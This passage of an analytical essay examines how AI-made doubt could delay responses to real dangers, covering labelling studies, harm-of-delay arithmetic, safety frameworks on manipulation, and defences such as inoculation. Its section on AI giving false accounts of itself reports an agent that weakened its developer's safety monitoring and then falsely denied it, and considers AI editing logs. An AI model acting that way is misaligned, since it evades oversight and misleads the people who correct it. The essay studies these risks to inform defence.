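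The warning about fake news raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16%. Someone who would otherwise have called half the items fake would now call about 54% fake. Genuine items lost about as much credibility as false ones, so people became no better at telling them apart. The art video had a slightly smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. Many people who watched the warning said they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe.

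The evidence for this effect is fragile. When Tulin and colleagues calculated each person's overall leaning towards "fake" or "true", the three groups did not clearly differ. The main analysis also treated each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which can make a chance difference look reliable.

The effect of labels is better documented. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, and rated either how accurate each one was or how willing they were to share it. Some headlines were the originals and others were ChatGPT's versions. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered these ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, while labeling it as false lowered them by 9.33.

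The AI label lowered the credibility of true headlines about as much as false ones, and it also lowered the credibility of human-written headlines when the researchers mislabelled them as AI-written. When the researchers labelled every AI-written headline, the label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points on a six-point scale. That is small compared with the 1.32 points by which people rated true headlines above false ones without labels.

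The second experiment explains some of this distrust, since people apparently objected to the lack of a journalist more than to the use of AI. The label had no clear effect on ratings from people who learned that AI had only polished a journalist's article or written a first draft. It lowered ratings from people who learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and from those who got no explanation, who seem to have assumed the same.

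### What equal distrust costs

If most of what people read is true, then by becoming equally suspicious of everything they lose far more from doubting true claims than they gain from doubting false ones.

Suppose someone sees 100 images, of which 90 are real and 10 are AI fakes. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that people correctly judged about 80% of real images but only 58% of AI-made ones in everyday scenes. The table compares a viewer with that accuracy to one who is ten percentage points less likely to believe any image, and to two extremes.

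| Viewer | Real images believed | Fakes believed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Has the error rates in the study | 72 | 4 | 22 |
| Is ten points more suspicious | 63 | 3 | 30 |
| Believes nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The extra suspicion stops the viewer from believing one fake but makes them reject nine real images. It is worthwhile only if believing a fake does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a real image. That can be true for someone about to send money to a stranger, and perhaps for a general looking at a video of an attack. But for ordinary news, nine real images are a lot to reject to avoid one fake. Even the viewer in the second row makes more mistakes in total than one who believes everything.

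The calculation changes with the share of fakes. If half of the images were fake, as they might be in some feeds during a war, ten percentage points of extra suspicion would lead people to reject five more real images and five more fakes out of every 100. Tulin and colleagues similarly note that most of the news an average person sees is accurate, but that scepticism may be more useful in a crisis.

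Becoming more discerning is different from becoming more suspicious. In the same image study, seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy on AI images from 42% to 56%, and on real ones from 78% to 82%. (Media literacy campaigns often make people more suspicious as well as more discerning.)

### Has trust collapsed?

Surveys don't show a general collapse in trust that began with generative AI. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, which covers 48 countries and territories, found that 40% of people trusted most news most of the time, the same as in the two previous years. In the United States, Gallup found in 2025 that only 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, the lowest it had recorded. But that figure had already fallen from 45% in 2018 to 34% in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and the decline then slowed from nearly three points a year to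 two.

These surveys ask about news organisations, and someone could trust a newspaper while doubting every video on their phone. But people don't seem to doubt every image they see either. The participants who recognised 58% of AI images in everyday scenes must have taken the other 42% for real, and in special scenarios they took about 60% of the fakes for real. They trusted the fakes too much, although they also rejected a fifth of the real images.

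The experiments also found no clear loss of trust. In Schiff and colleagues' studies, calling a report fake didn't lower trust in the media compared with not responding, and Grohmann and colleagues found no clear difference in trust between their two groups. The labels Altay and Gilardi tested didn't change trust in news or make unlabelled headlines less believable. However, participants saw at most a few claims or labels in one sitting, and years of fakes and denials could have a larger effect.

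In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to give randomly chosen readers an exercise showing how hard it is to tell real images from AI-made ones. The exercise lowered readers' trust in news by 0.1 standard deviations and also lowered their trust in the *Süddeutsche*. Yet they visited the newspaper's digital pages 2.5% more each day immediately afterward. After five months, 1.1% more of the subscribers in this group had kept their subscriptions, which cut the cancellation rate by about a third.

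Campante and colleagues suggest that readers used the newspaper more, despite trusting it slightly less, because a reliable source becomes more valuable when there is more false information elsewhere. But these readers already thought the newspaper was worth reading. Someone who distrusts all newspapers might respond to the same exercise by giving up on news.

### Does distrust limit itself?

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford argues optimistically that AI propaganda would eventually defeat itself. People in persuasion experiments give the models the benefit of the doubt, but if models start to spread lies, Stafford argues, people will learn not to trust them and the models will stop being persuasive. Stafford compares models with books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years without destroying human reason.

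For this to happen, people would have to notice the lies, but in the conspiracy experiments their trust in AI rose slightly after a chatbot misled them. Distrust would also have to make people harder to persuade, and it may not. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could have been due to chance, even though nearly everyone believed the AI label.

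Warning people about the AI's aim doesn't seem to make it much less persuasive either. In *Just the Facts*, the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when participants knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, or when the researchers presented the conversation as a debate. People who read an argument can judge its evidence for themselves, whoever wrote it. A headline gives them much less to judge, which may be why labels lowered belief in headlines but not the effect of arguments. In both studies, though, the AI's arguments were largely sound, and people might become more wary after years of bad ones.

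Even if Stafford is right, a doubt campaign can succeed without anyone trusting it. Suppose the factory's owner sends the town a mass of AI-written reports about the solvent in its water, some supporting the health agency and some opposing it, until the citizen decides that any report could be fake. She stops believing the agency's reports as well as the owner's, so she no longer supports closing the factory. To convince her that the solvent was safe, the owner would still need her to believe his reports.

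PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments in which fabricated videos hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers knew they were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to believe the footage but didn't repair the reputations. The damage largely faded within a week, so a campaigner who wanted years of delay would have to keep producing new videos.

The owner's plan also depends on the citizen's distrust spreading from anonymous reports to the health agency. In the experiments with labels and false denials, distrust hardly spread, and the German readers turned more to a newspaper they already used. If the citizen can call the agency or ask a doctor she has known for years, the flood of reports may only make her more likely to do so, unless she already distrusts both.

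## When could AI-made doubt contribute to a catastrophe?

A doubt campaign contributes to a catastrophe by delaying the response to a danger that already exists. Doubt is therefore most dangerous when the harm grows with time, when nobody can act until many others agree, and when the evidence is too technical for most people to check.

### What a delay costs

The expected harm from a campaign is the harm per year, times the years of delay, times the increase in the probability of delay. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a pesticide kills 1,000 people a year and a dispute about the evidence would keep it on sale for another five years. If a single government decides, and the campaign lowers the chance that it acts at once from 95% to 90%, the campaign causes 250 deaths on average (1,000 × 5 × 0.05).

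Now suppose a ban works only if twelve governments agree to it. If each is 95% likely to agree, and they decide independently, all twelve agree 54% of the time. If each is only 90% likely, that falls to 28%. The same small loss of confidence raises the probability of delay by 26 percentage points instead of five. If deaths also double every year because sales are spreading, a five-year delay leads to 31,000 deaths instead of 5,000. The table shows the average number of deaths the campaign causes in each case.

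| Who has to agree | Deaths stay at 1,000 a year | Deaths double every year |
|---|---|---|
| One government | 250 | 1,550 |
| Twelve governments | about 1,300 | about 8,000 |

The more technical the evidence is, the more confidence the campaign can destroy. An official who had seen farm workers collapse would hardly waver, but one who had only read a statistical study might.

The bottom row is probably too high, because governments copy each other. If all twelve always made the same decision, needing twelve would be no worse than needing one. Also, only the deaths that AI adds should be attributed to it. If the manufacturer could have brought each government down to 91% without AI, that is about 1,200 of the 8,000 deaths. Finally, the example assumes that the pesticide kills people. If it doesn't, the delay spares farmers an unnecessary ban.

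Some dangers cause their harm all at once rather than year after year. If a dam will burst in March, an argument that delays repairs until April does as much harm as one that delays them for ten years. In such cases, the expected harm from doubt is the size of the disaster times the increase in the probability that people act too late.

### A pandemic warning

A short delay early in an outbreak can do great harm, because infections that double every five days increase sixteenfold in 20 days. The evidence at that stage may be a few dozen patients and some genetic sequences, which only specialists can interpret. Closing borders is so expensive that governments want to be nearly sure before they do it. An exporter, or a government afraid of losing trade, could gain from three weeks of argument about whether the virus spreads between people.

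But that same speed soon ends doubt about whether the disease is dangerous, because people can see that the local hospital is full. They can then doubt only what they can't see for themselves, such as whether a new vaccine is safe. Doubt also lasts longer when the disease is slow. HIV usually takes years to make someone ill, which may be one reason Mbeki's doubts about AIDS science did so much damage in South Africa.

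Cheap precautions are also harder to block. A campaign that might stop a government from closing its airports would struggle to stop it from ordering tests.

### Evidence that an AI system is dangerous

All three conditions for dangerous doubt would hold if testers reported that an AI model disables its monitoring when it seems to be unobserved. Their evidence would be transcripts from artificial tests, and the developer could reply, sometimes correctly, that the tests were unrealistic or that the model had misread an instruction. The model would stay on sale during the dispute. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals, so it has a reason to wait for them, and governments have a similar reason to wait for each other. The possible harm would grow as more businesses came to depend on the model and as its developer used it to build the next one.

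Manufactured doubts last until something visible happens. If an AI system shut down a city's hospitals, few people would go on doubting that such systems can be dangerous, although they might argue about whether a human attacker had directed it. But a visible accident helps only if it comes before the worst one and people can recover from it. A catastrophe that took a single afternoon would leave no time for doubt once it began, so doubt could contribute only by weakening earlier warnings. Doubt's role therefore depends on how long the warning lasts.

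### Companies and states

Companies that sell harmful products have the clearest motive to create doubt, and tobacco companies delayed action against smoking for decades without AI. Such products tend to do harm slowly, so companies are most likely to contribute to slow catastrophes such as climate change. Few companies would gain from prolonging an epidemic if it forced their offices to close.

States can also hide evidence, for example by refusing to let inspectors in, which makes it easier to dispute whatever remains. If governments agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models, a state that broke the agreement would want the others to doubt the evidence, which might be satellite pictures of a data centre or estimates of its power use. Any response would probably need several governments to agree, as with the pesticide ban, so the state could delay it by giving the more reluctant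 ones a reason to wait, even without convincing them that it was innocent.

### Do AI developers use the tobacco companies' methods?

Several critics say that AI companies mislead the public. Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*, argues that they do so knowingly, as other companies have before them, and cites a European Environment Agency collection of cases in which ignoring early warnings led to harm. These cases are a good reason to check what AI companies say, but proving the accusation would take evidence about the AI companies themselves, such as the internal files that proved the case against the tobacco companies.

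Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, accuses the industry of following a seven-move playbook. In the first move, companies fund university ethics centres or focus on the safety of their models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that the watchdog Public Citizen criticised AI companies for warning about cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation. Mulgan and Public Citizen both accuse the companies of delaying regulation while talking openly about danger. If they are right, the method resembles Coca-Cola's funding of exercise research more than the Frank Statement, because it doesn't require anyone to doubt that the danger is real.

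AI developers have warned the public about their own products, which is the best answer to the comparison with tobacco. Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that these warnings are sincere. He notes that many of the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, endorsed finding ways to control the pace of AI development.

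Alexander makes a strong case that the general warnings are sincere. But a company can sincerely warn about AI in general and still dispute a particular finding about the model it is selling. A general warning poses little risk to its business, because no regulator can withdraw "AI" from sale, while a finding about one model might force it to withdraw a product. Tobacco-style tactics would therefore show up in how developers respond to unwelcome test results, more than in their speeches about the future.

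Suspicion of AI companies can also create doubt about the danger. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that extinction warnings can double as advertising for a very powerful technology. A warning can be both sincere and good for sales. But if a reader decides that a company would issue the warning whether or not it was true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the reader should ignore it. The reader would still have no reason to ignore the academics in the survey, who have no product to sell.

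### A campaign against the people who warn

The nearest thing to a doubt campaign about AI risk began after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts that drew 173 million views. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) sorts more than 10,000 Twitter posts from the backlash into nine lines of attack, such as calling people who worry about AI a "doomer cult" or linking them to the "woke left". Each spiked right after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to political groups close to the AI industry, or to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of that political work. Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

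Most of these attacks targeted the people giving the warnings, as Barton did when he demanded Mann's funding records. But Johnston searched for accounts already making these attacks, so the data can't show how much of the wider scepticism came from the industry. Posts with 173 million views would also have provoked a lot of unpaid criticism. Johnston acknowledges that some critics had no known industry ties, and that the groups warning about AI are themselves well funded and deserve scrutiny.

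It is also debatable whether doubt about extinction counts as manufactured doubt, which has to target a claim that people are justified in being confident about. Fewer than half of the researchers in Alexander's survey put the chance below 10%, but that is still a lot of experts, and someone who agrees with them isn't a victim of propaganda. An attack on a well-documented test result would be a much clearer case of manufactured doubt.

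The warnings have received attention despite the backlash. Johnston describes weeks of serious news coverage after the resignation and cites Blue Rose Research polling which suggests that AI's salience with the public rose more in a week than in the past year. Many lawmakers also began calling for regulation. But people can pay attention to a warning without believing it, and Johnston thinks the backlash is in many ways working.

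Public concern doesn't guarantee action, as the long wait for tobacco regulation showed. A campaign that failed to persuade the public could still delay action by giving a few legislators a reason to wait. People who are concerned about AI in general also might not believe a technical report about a particular model.

### When an AI system gives a false account of itself

An AI system could create doubt about its own conduct without any company or state asking it to. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. A campaign would require more than one false denial, such as a series of denials that kept investigators unsure long enough for the system to continue what it had denied doing.

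Even a single false denial can cause delay if investigators rely on the system's own account of what it did. The problem is worse if the system can edit the logs, or if investigators use another copy of the system to read them. Records that the system can't change would settle most of these disputes quickly, however well it argued.

### How official risk assessments treat persuasion

According to Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI-generated content can measurably change people's beliefs in experiments, with larger effects from models that used more computing power. But it found little evidence so far of such content manipulating people at scale.

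OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling severe risks from new models, tracked persuasion as a main risk alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced these with three categories that leave out persuasion, a change some critics singled out, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Manufactured doubt would probably fail at least one of these tests, because it works slowly and nobody has managed to measure how much delay it caused even for tobacco. The deaths that a delay causes are irreversible, but it is hard to show which deaths those are.

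OpenAI says it now deals with persuasion through rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The restriction on lobbying may fit doubt campaigns better than the old category did, since a company trying to delay a regulation is usually lobbying. But a restriction on use doesn't measure how good a model is at creating doubt.

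Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm is a likely result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still labels this threshold exploratory. It recommends the same protection against theft as for a model that could help someone make biological weapons, but argues against costlier protection, partly because of the "lower velocity of harm scenarios" and partly because society can defend itself.

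This argument is reasonable for false beliefs, since slow harm leaves people time to notice and correct them. It is weaker for doubt, because a doubt campaign works by persuading people not to use that time.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the threshold with 610 people. On most measures, the model changed beliefs and behaviour more than a set of flashcards did, but not significantly more than the previous model. It did not come near the level that would trigger an alert.

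*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and reports a larger set of tests, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated a policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100, then talked to a model that argued for one side. If the model argued against someone's initial view, the researchers counted a change of belief only if the person's rating crossed the midpoint of 50. A fall from 55 to 45 therefore counted, but a fall from 95 to 55 did not, although it was four times as large.

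The measures of behaviour have the same gap. In the policy tests, participants could sign a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted signatures for the side the model had argued for. This method would not register an effect on someone who had become too unsure to sign for their original side, even though a doubt campaign would have fully succeeded with that person.

Akbulut and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model encouraged them to doubt their environment, and less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. These are only correlations, and the study didn't correct for the number of comparisons. It also doesn't cover using AI to write material for influence campaigns, which is how Philip Morris used it.

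Independent testers have focused on whether models agree to persuade people at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never tried to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that refuses to recruit terrorists might still readily help someone question a sound toxicology study, because that is a very different kind of request.

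None of these assessments measures how much a model can lower confidence in a true claim. Google DeepMind could partly fill this gap with its existing data by reporting how far scores fell among people who started above 80. But the policies were matters of opinion, and the researchers invented the investments and supplements, so a proper test would have to use established findings.

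## Which defences protect confidence in true claims?

Suppose a campaign has lowered the citizen's credence that the solvent causes cancer from 0.95 to 0.7. A fact-checker then shows her that one of the factory owner's claims was false. If she stops believing that claim but her credence stays at 0.7, she still doesn't support closing the factory. If the experience also makes her trust the health agency less, the fact-check has helped the owner. A defence against doubt works only if people regain the confidence that the evidence justifies, but many studies of defences mainly measure whether people stop believing falsehoods.

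### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading technique before they meet it. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) tested it against the Oregon petition, whose organisers say that more than 31,000 American scientists have rejected the idea of catastrophic warming from carbon dioxide. The 2,167 participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, both before and after reading some material.

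| What people read | Change in their estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about climate (a word puzzle) | +0.4 |
| A message that 97% of climate scientists agree | +19.7 |
| The petition | −9.0 |
| The 97% message, then the petition | −0.5 |
| The 97% message, a general warning, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% message, a detailed warning, then the petition | +12.7 |

The petition cancelled the effect of the true message, and among Republicans it left estimates 8 points lower than at the start. The general warning, which told people that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided, preserved a third of the true message's gain. The detailed warning preserved two thirds. It also told people that some signatures were fake, including those of Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls, and that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate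 science.

Both warnings repeated that scientists agree, so some of the benefit may have come from reading the true message twice. The detailed warning also answered the exact petition that people were about to read, but defenders rarely know a campaign's next argument that precisely.

In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker avoided both problems by warning people about a technique and using tobacco as the example. In one experiment, 392 Americans read either nothing or a warning about a cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians, and some of them then saw the Oregon petition. Average estimates of scientific agreement were 54.5% with neither the warning nor the petition, 44.5% with only the petition, 51.6% with both, and 50.4% with only the warning. These differences could have been chance, but the petition had a clearer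 effect on strong supporters of free markets, and the warning removed that effect. The lower estimate among people who read only the warning is still a concern, because the warning itself may have reduced confidence in a true claim.

Their other experiment, with 714 people, used a news article with false balance. The article lowered estimates of the scientific consensus from 68.9% to 63.5%, but people who also read a warning about how tobacco companies had staged fake debates estimated 70.0%. People who read a plain message about the consensus before the article estimated 86.1%, so the article did not undo the true message the way the petition had. The researchers suggest this is because the petition denied the consensus outright, while the article only implied that scientists were divided. The warning also lowered trust in the contrarian scientists without clearly changing trust in climate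 scientists.

These studies mostly show that warnings protect people's idea of what scientists think. In the false-balance experiment, neither the article nor the warning clearly changed whether people accepted climate change itself.

In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) showed most of their 6,816 participants 20 real tweets attacking climate science or climate policy. Among participants who received no warning, the tweets lowered belief that climate change is real by 0.19 standard deviations. These participants also did less of a task that funded tree planting, a drop of 0.24 standard deviations.

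None of the six warnings tested clearly protected belief or behaviour. Five helped people feel as positive about climate action after the first tweet as they had before it, but this protection had mostly gone by the twentieth. A reminder to ask whether each statement was accurate made people slightly better at telling true climate statements from false ones, but did not make them more confident that the climate is changing.

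The warnings may have failed because they were short and general. One, for example, said that climate scientists are trustworthy but did not explain any trick. Still, a campaign that uses AI is more likely to send people 20 messages than one, so this failure is probably a better guide than the earlier successes. Even a good warning may need repeating, since *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes mixed evidence on how long the protection lasts.

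### Answering the critic

If nobody has warned the audience, someone can still reply. Two researchers from Schmid and colleagues' study of the invented vaccine had earlier tested what a reply should contain in six experiments with 1,773 people. In one, a denier said that nobody should have to take a vaccine that was not 100% safe. An advocate could reply with facts about the vaccine's safety, or could name the denier's technique as an "impossible expectation" and explain that no medical product is completely safe, not even aspirin.

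Both replies reduced the damage by similar amounts, between 0.2 and 0.33 standard deviations, and using both was not clearly better than using one. The denier did the most harm when nobody replied. Replying showed no sign of backfiring, even among American conservatives, who were more easily swayed by the denier and benefited most when the advocate named the denier's technique.

Naming the technique is especially useful against doubt because a demand for perfect safety contains no false statement for a fact-checker to correct. The demand raises how sure people think they must be before they act. The factory's owner did this when he argued that a town should be 96% sure before closing a factory. An advocate can point this out without reading the latest study. But defenders of a weak finding can use the same reply against honest critics, so someone must still judge whether the critic is asking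 for too much.

### Do these defences damage true claims?

Some common defences make people doubt true information too. For *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, tips on judging news, or news coverage about misinformation. Participants then rated two false and three true statements from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate).

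In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician responsible lowered ratings of false statements by 0.35 points and ratings of true ones by 0.11. If it had the same effects on every claim people saw, it would do more harm than good wherever true claims outnumbered false ones by more than about three to one. Tips on spotting biased news lowered ratings of true statements by 0.10 without clearly affecting ratings of false ones. Results in Poland were similar, while those in Hong Kong could have been due to chance. Only the fact-checks in the United States made people better at telling true from false.

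Both the damage and the benefits had disappeared when the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later. Most of the posts also left trust in journalists, scientists and other institutions unchanged.

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that added scepticism may come partly from study design, for instance when researchers show people more false items than true ones. That explanation doesn't fit this study, which used more true statements than false ones. The consensus statement also cites a meta-analysis that found inoculation improves people's ability to tell true from false overall.

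A warning can be specific enough that it doesn't make people doubt other information. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O’Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) warned people about extreme portrayals of climate change on social media. The 521 participants got better at recognising such posts because they saw more manipulation in the doom messages specifically (*d* = 0.68). So a defender should probably describe one trick and say where people can find reliable evidence, and avoid telling them that misinformation is everywhere.

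### Replies by chatbots

An LLM can respond to a person's specific reason for doubting a claim, which a leaflet can't do. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, 1,947 people described their main reservation about climate change. The most common was that climate change has natural causes, but others felt overwhelmed by the problem or worried about what climate policies would cost. A conversation with an LLM made people less sure of their reservation, while a standard message about scientific consensus had no clear effect on it. The conversation also increased people's willingness to make sacrifices for the climate more than the message did. About 35% to 40% of the LLM's effect remained after a month.

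Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* reports less encouraging results from a University of Queensland study. Talking to ChatGPT had small, inconsistent effects on sceptics, and these effects tended to fade.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most useful trial, which compared a chatbot with good leaflets. It recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and other cancers, or who weren't sure whether their children had been. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27%. Some then spent at least three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which was given each parent's main reason for holding back, while others spent the same time reading their government's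 ordinary vaccine information.

The chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.48 standard deviations compared with no message, or by 0.33 when its replies were short. The government information raised it by 0.53. After 45 days, the chatbot's effect had disappeared, but the government information still had a modest effect. Neither increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated.

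In this trial, personal replies worked no better than a carefully written 600-word text. The parents may have lacked information more than they doubted it, and a chatbot might help more against a specific argument from a campaign. But the trial gives reason not to judge a defence by what people say straight after a conversation. Conversations with AI also may not prepare people for the next argument. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that they lowered belief in false claims but did not make people better at judging claims on their own later.

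### Does AI make rebuttal as cheap as attack?

AI speeds up the writing of rebuttals. An agency that once needed a week to answer a critique of its study can now draft a reply within minutes and have an expert check it the same day. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) shows that AI can help even when the facts are new, as it reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk.

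Thresholds can help defenders too. If the owner has done just enough to lower the citizen's credence to 0.75, the agency needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.33 to bring her back to 0.8. The agency can also reply under its own name, while a company that hides its role risks being discovered.

A doubt campaign can choose whom it reaches more easily than a health agency's chatbot can. Philip Morris put posters in shops and wrote to its customers, but people who doubt a vaccine have to open the chatbot themselves, and few will. Even people in paid studies lose interest. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, 11% of the parents assigned to a chatbot started the session but left before answering, compared with 3% of the other parents.

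Bago, Muller and Bonnefon point out in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science* that sceptics also avoid the subject. They used AI to reword headlines about climate science, without changing the facts, so that sceptics would expect to disagree with them less. Sceptics engaged more with the reworded headlines. But readers who learned that an agency had reworded its headlines to get past their objections might trust it less.

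It may be easier to wait until people ask. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026), 1,201 people started their own conversations with an LLM to learn which personal actions help the climate most. Afterwards they had fewer misconceptions and stronger intentions to take those actions, but all of them were already concerned about the climate. Someone with doubts about a vaccine is more likely to ask a doctor or an everyday chatbot than a special debunking tool, so how ordinary chatbots answer such questions probably matters more than how persuasive a debunking tool is.

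### What model safeguards can stop

AI companies can train a model to refuse requests, or put a truth constraint on it. Refusal works best when the request itself shows the harm. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade benchmark to test this on 600 topics, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and terrorism. The benchmark instructs one LLM to persuade a second, which plays a person who rejects the statement, and a third judges whether the first one tried. It doesn't measure whether the attempt would work on a real person.

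The results depend heavily on the model's version. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics after the researchers told the companies about their findings in 2025. Yet Google's later Gemini 3 Pro was the model that complied with almost any request in Kowal and colleagues' tests of February 2026. A safeguard in one version may be missing from the next, so testers need to check each release.

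Anthropic's models almost never argued for extreme positions, but a model that refuses those may still argue for milder ones. Costello and colleagues used the benchmark's judge on their own conversations and found that Claude Opus 4.6, when told to argue for conspiracy theories, did so 97% of the time. A campaign can also avoid the big companies' models. Begmuratov's *Reproducing FAR.AI’s study on LLMs* tested four models that anyone can download, and they promoted conspiracy theories in 85% to 100% of cases.

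The benchmark hardly tests attempts to create doubt. In the published runs, the simulated person's belief in a statement starts between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the model always argues for the statement. The software can also start the belief higher and have the model argue against the statement, so researchers could give it a list of established findings and count how often models argue against them.

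They would then have to decide which attempts are harmful. A reviewer, a student and a lobbyist may have good reason to ask for a study's weak points. A model that refused them all would block honest critics, including the next Marshall and Warren. A handful of companies would also be deciding which scientific views people could get help expressing. This is the strongest free speech objection to refusal, and it applies most to doubt because questioning accepted claims is a normal part of science.

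A truth constraint avoids some of this problem because it lets a model argue for anything it can support accurately. But it can't stop paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because a fact-checker looks at one statement at a time and each may pass. Costello and colleagues distinguish between the "local" truth of each claim and the "global" truth of the conclusion the claims support together.

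### A test for one-sided evidence

A test for paltering would have to compare what a model includes with what it leaves out. In the solvent example, 14 of the 20 equally good studies found that the solvent causes cancer, and six found no effect. Each of the 14 doubles the odds that it causes cancer, and each of the six halves them. If an LLM accurately describes only one of the 14 and five of the six, a fact-checker would find no errors. But a reader who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the solvent causes cancer and trusts the answer ends up at 0.06, while someone who reads all 20 studies ends up at 0.996.

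The test could measure that gap by asking models ordinary questions about subjects on which experts have already weighed the evidence, then comparing readers' credences with the experts'. Counting the studies on each side would miss false balance, since an answer that cites three studies for a claim and three against it would look fair but leave the reader's credence at 0.5, even where experts are confident.

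In a second part of the test, evaluators could ask a model to criticise studies that it should treat alike. If it treats faults as serious in studies that report harm but excuses the same faults in studies that report none, it is biased, even if every fault is real.

When someone asks for only one side, the model could supply it and add a sentence on what the rest of the evidence shows. Such a statement protected Imundo and Rapp's readers from a contrarian's arguments, so it might help in a conversation. It would not protect readers of a report or letter, because the campaign could delete the added sentence before others read the text.

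### Consultations that are harder to flood

Officials can protect a consultation without deciding which arguments are true. The British health department, for example, filtered out suspected bots without reading any opinions. Detecting AI-written text is a weaker defence, because detectors make mistakes and a person who writes poorly or in a second language may have an honest reason to use AI.

Identity checks would help most where a campaign has used people's names without asking. In the Californian case, the agency could have emailed everyone on the list at once and counted only the comments they confirmed. This would not have stopped the Philip Morris letters, because real people had sent them. Identity checks also discourage people who need anonymity, such as a factory worker who wants to report what the factory does with its solvent. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on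 anonymous campaign leaflets for similar reasons. An agency could reduce the risk by confirming names privately and publishing comments without them.

It would help more if officials stopped treating the number of responses as evidence. If they group responses by argument, 20,000 letters calling a rule too expensive become one objection, which officials can check against the actual costs. American agencies already have to answer significant comments, however few people make them. To learn what the public thinks, officials can survey 1,000 people at random, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points, and a campaign can't add respondents to the survey.

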